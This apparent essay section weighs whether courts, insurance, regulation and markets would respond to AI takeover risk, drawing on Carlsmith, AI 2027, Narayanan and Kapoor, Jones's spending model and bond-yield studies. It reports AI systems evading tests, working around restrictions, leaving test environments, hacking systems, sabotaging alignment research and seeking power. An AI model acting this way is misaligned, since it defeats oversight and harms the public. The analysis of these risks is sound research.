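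Courts act after someone has suffered harm and traced it to a company that can pay. Lawsuits take years, but a company that expects to lose them has a reason to be careful now. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. With insurance, a developer could start paying before any harm occurs. If it has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, a fair premium is $1 billion a year. However, insurers have no past cases from which to estimate that chance. Neither they nor the developer can pay more than they own, and after a takeover there would be no court to award damages.

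Researchers respond to what Carlsmith calls warning shots, such as a fairly weak AI system lying, breaking out of a test environment or taking resources without permission. Developers can retrain such a system quickly, but they may correct only the behaviour they saw. If they penalise lies, the system may learn to avoid only the lies that get detected. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will notice, so the warnings could stop while the problem remains.

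Governments can respond to a feared harm as well as to an accident, but they are often slow. Carlsmith's example is climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, senior officials began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and scientists were approaching a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse. Companies that profit from delay can block a law, and governments can reject one for fear of falling behind another country.

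### What the models already assume

Compute-anchored models mostly leave out protective responses. Even in GATE, investment responds to expected profits but not to danger. If people slowed AI development out of fear, advanced AI would arrive later than these models forecast.

The charge of omission is wrong about Carlsmith, who devotes a section of his argument to how people might correct AI systems that seek power. He expects a serious incident to lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and perhaps bans on some kinds of system. He bases his 35 percent chance that High-impact failures don't happen partly on people responding to earlier warnings, and his 60 percent chance of avoiding Disempowerment partly on the world acting after a trillion dollars of damage.

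Together, these figures imply a 74 percent chance (1 − 0.65 × 0.40) that people avoid disempowerment once they are building attractive but misaligned systems. The superforecasters' figures for the same two premises imply a chance of almost 99 percent. Both estimates already include adaptation, so a critic who reduced Carlsmith's 5 percent because "people will adapt" would be counting adaptation twice, unless the critic could show that Carlsmith had underestimated it.

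Carlsmith supports the 74 percent mainly with historical comparisons. His hopeful examples are that nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors, nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and people have refrained from cloning humans. His main discouraging example is climate change. Such cases show that people sometimes restrain a tempting technology, but nobody could derive a figure of 74 or 99 percent from them.

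AI 2027 includes a protective response in one of its two endings. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that staff at the leading company notice signs that its AI is sabotaging alignment research, and someone resigns and leaks the warnings to the New York Times. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to slow down. In the ending the team thought more likely, they keep racing and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they pause for a few months and switch to a safer way of building AI, which works.

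Lifland says that even the good ending needs luck, because the company's lead over China is too short for anyone to properly test whether the safer method has worked. The team tried to write an ending with a longer slowdown but could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic to them. Their model of time horizons provides no evidence for this judgement about how governments would behave.

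### The case for adaptation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think takeover probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, make the strongest argument that ordinary responses will be enough. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that people should focus on keeping capable AI from gaining power instead of trying to guarantee that a powerful AI has good aims.

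They expect organisations to do much of this out of self-interest, because a company gives a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put such a system in charge of a factory. People also have many forms of control between approving every action and trusting the AI completely. They can audit a system, monitor it, give it access only to what it needs, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit.

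Narayanan and Kapoor support this with industrial history. American steamboat, mining, meatpacking and clothing companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the cost. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo has been cautious and has the best safety results, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, about three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

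That was a very fast response, but regulators already had the power to suspend a permit, and everyone could see who had been hurt and by whose car. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this case with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm the recommendation algorithms do and regulators have been slow. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. They also leave military AI out of their argument, although it is one of the more obvious ways an AI system could gain power.

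"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out whether it is. It compares this to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled that out. The comparison is useful, but misalignment researchers have no agreed measurement and do not know how long they have, whereas the astronomers knew exactly what to measure and had seven years to do it.

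### Where adaptation could fail

The first difficulty is that takeover risk is an externality. A company that deploys a risky system keeps the profit, while everyone shares the risk. Each deployment may add little danger, so even a fairly responsible company may go ahead, and the small risks accumulate. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that regulation has solved this problem before. They see little reason for countries to compete by lowering their standards, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. They point out that there was a race to build nuclear weapons but none to build nuclear power stations. This reply works for car crashes and failed power grids, but not for a takeover, which would not stop at the careless country's border.

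A system may also hide its faults, so that nothing triggers a protective response. Carlsmith describes an early example in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to keep simulated organisms from multiplying too fast. His program tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying until it was over. Ofria noticed and randomised the tests to make them harder to recognise.

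Ofria's experiment gives some support to both sides. Very simple programs learned to pass a safety test while remaining unsafe, but a person noticed and improved the test. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep catching such deception, because developers can examine the inside of a system and use other AI to help detect it. Carlsmith doubts that success with simple systems is much evidence about systems that are better than people at predicting what a test will detect.

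AI may also advance faster than institutions can respond. If METR's time horizons double every four months, a law that takes two years to pass and enforce will take effect after six doublings, when AI can complete tasks 64 times as long. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that organisations are slow to adopt AI for important work, even when it is able to do that work. But they concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt it. An AI system that had escaped its developers' control would not have to wait either. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that the gradual arrival of AI's effects would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies, though the essay accepts that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right for other reasons.

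Finally, an adversary adapts too. A rising copper price eases scarcity partly because no adversary is trying to get around it. According to Carlsmith, an AI system seeking power might copy itself to other computers, earn or steal money, and pay or persuade people to help. He adds that it would face better defences than today's, some of them run by other AI systems, and might have to compete with other misaligned systems. The outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders improve faster, and the historical examples provide little evidence about which will.

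Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that policymakers will have to "react nimbly to unforeseeable impacts". For example, governments could help hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software, and require better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government has done little of this, because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Their argument therefore depends on a kind of policymaking that they think the government does badly.

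### A model in which effort responds to danger

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works out how strong the response ought to be. In his model, society faces a single risk of extinction at the end of a decade. Until then, it can spend part of its income on reducing the risk, which is

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here x is the spending, δ₀ is the risk if people spend nothing, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α is how well the spending works. The best policy is to spend until another dollar on safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. This gives

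s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income spent, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is about 180 years of average consumption. With a risk of 1 percent and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent, so society should spend nearly that share of its income.

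Jones's central assumptions are more favourable to spending. He assumes that half of the risk can be removed, and that spending a whole year's income would remove half of that portion. The table gives his results for different levels of danger. The last row is not one of his results, but comes from putting 5 percent into the same equations.

| Risk if people spend nothing | Best share of income to spend each year | Remaining risk |
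|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.2% |
| 5% | about 33% | about 2.8% |

These shares are very large, even though they don't include the value of protecting future generations. Even a strong response may not make people safe, because half of the risk would remain however much was spent. If the risk is below about 0.24 percent, the best response is to spend nothing.

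Nobody has measured how well spending on AI safety works, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values for the uncertain parameters. The best share of income to spend on safety averaged 8.1 percent. In a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he raised the maximum risk from 2 to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. The averages depend on the ranges he chose, but the best share was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the original runs.

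The model describes what a society should do if it knows the risk and decides as one. Jones says that AI companies impose huge costs on others, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. In his equations, with his central assumptions, the first dollar spent on safety is worth about $4.20 to society as a whole. If society consists of five equal groups that each count only their own members' lives, the same dollar is worth about 85 cents to the group that spends it. No group then spends anything, although together they should spend 15.8 percent.

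Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. This shows that people will give up a lot of output to avoid a danger of this size. But during the pandemic people could see others dying of the disease, and each person who stayed at home gained some protection by doing so.

### What interest rates can reveal

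If investors expected transformative AI soon, they might respond before governments did. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that their expectations should show up in real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now. People who expect to be dead have less reason too. In both cases, borrowers have to offer more to attract savings. In the standard formula, the real interest rate is

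r = ρ + θg + δ

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is now the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1 percent, θ is 1 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the rate is 3 percent. Expected growth of 30 percent would raise it to 31 percent, and a 5 percent yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 8.

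Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap, so there are fewer independent observations than the graphs appear to show, but surveys of forecasters in 89 countries gave similar results. In an earlier online post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

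Low rates are better evidence against near-certainty than against a moderate risk. Suppose investors think there is a probability p that AI will make a 30-year bond worthless to them before it matures, because they will be either dead or so rich that the money no longer matters. The bond's yearly yield then has to rise by

ln(1 / (1 − p)) / 30

For a probability of 50 percent, this is 2.3 percentage points, which would be hard to miss. For 10 percent, it is only 0.35 points, which changes in government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide. An efficient market could therefore price in Carlsmith's revised estimate without any clear sign of it.

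The theory has other weak points. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect on saving depends on the kind of growth AI brings. If AI merely gave people more of what they already have, they would value extra money less. If it offered something new, such as a treatment that added decades to life, they might save more to afford it. Uncertainty about the future can also make people save more, which lowers rates. However, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) finds that rates could rise substantially before transformative AI arrives if people's wealth at that point determines how much of the automated labour they control.

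The first direct test went against the simple prediction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined American government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

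Under the standard formula, yields fall when investors expect slower growth or think extinction is less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release corresponds to a drop of either 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth or 0.098 points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome. The drop in probability is hard to believe as a lasting change, because thirty such drops would total almost 3 points, and investors would have had to start with a probability of nearly 3 percent a year.

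Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. Good news about AI may enrich people who save a lot and want safe bonds, or it may make the government's debts look easier to repay. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. Investors seem to react to AI, but nobody can yet tell from bond prices whether they fear it.

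Interest rates would also do little to slow AI development. Higher rates would make data centres more expensive to finance, but rates would rise whether people were hopeful or fearful about AI, and an investor who expected enormous profits could easily afford them. If yields fall when AI advances, as they did in the test, borrowing to build more AI becomes slightly cheaper.

### Responses in 2026

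In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Carlsmith expects this kind of correction after a warning shot, and Anthropic made it without a law forcing it to, but not especially quickly. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that in July one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. The delay occurred even though the model had not been hiding what it did.

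Governments have gained new powers too. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine providers 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). These powers come from the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, more than five years earlier. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission might open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If so, the Commission could not act until a model was released.

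In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that the statement's organisers cite this decision. A commitment to pause when a system becomes too dangerous is a direct form of adaptive response, since the danger itself triggers the pause. But a company that pauses alone may lose ground to less careful rivals, so competition can weaken such a commitment just when it would matter. The safer ending of AI 2027 depends on the leading company agreeing to slow down, and without a prior commitment, the company would have to make that decision under competitive pressure.
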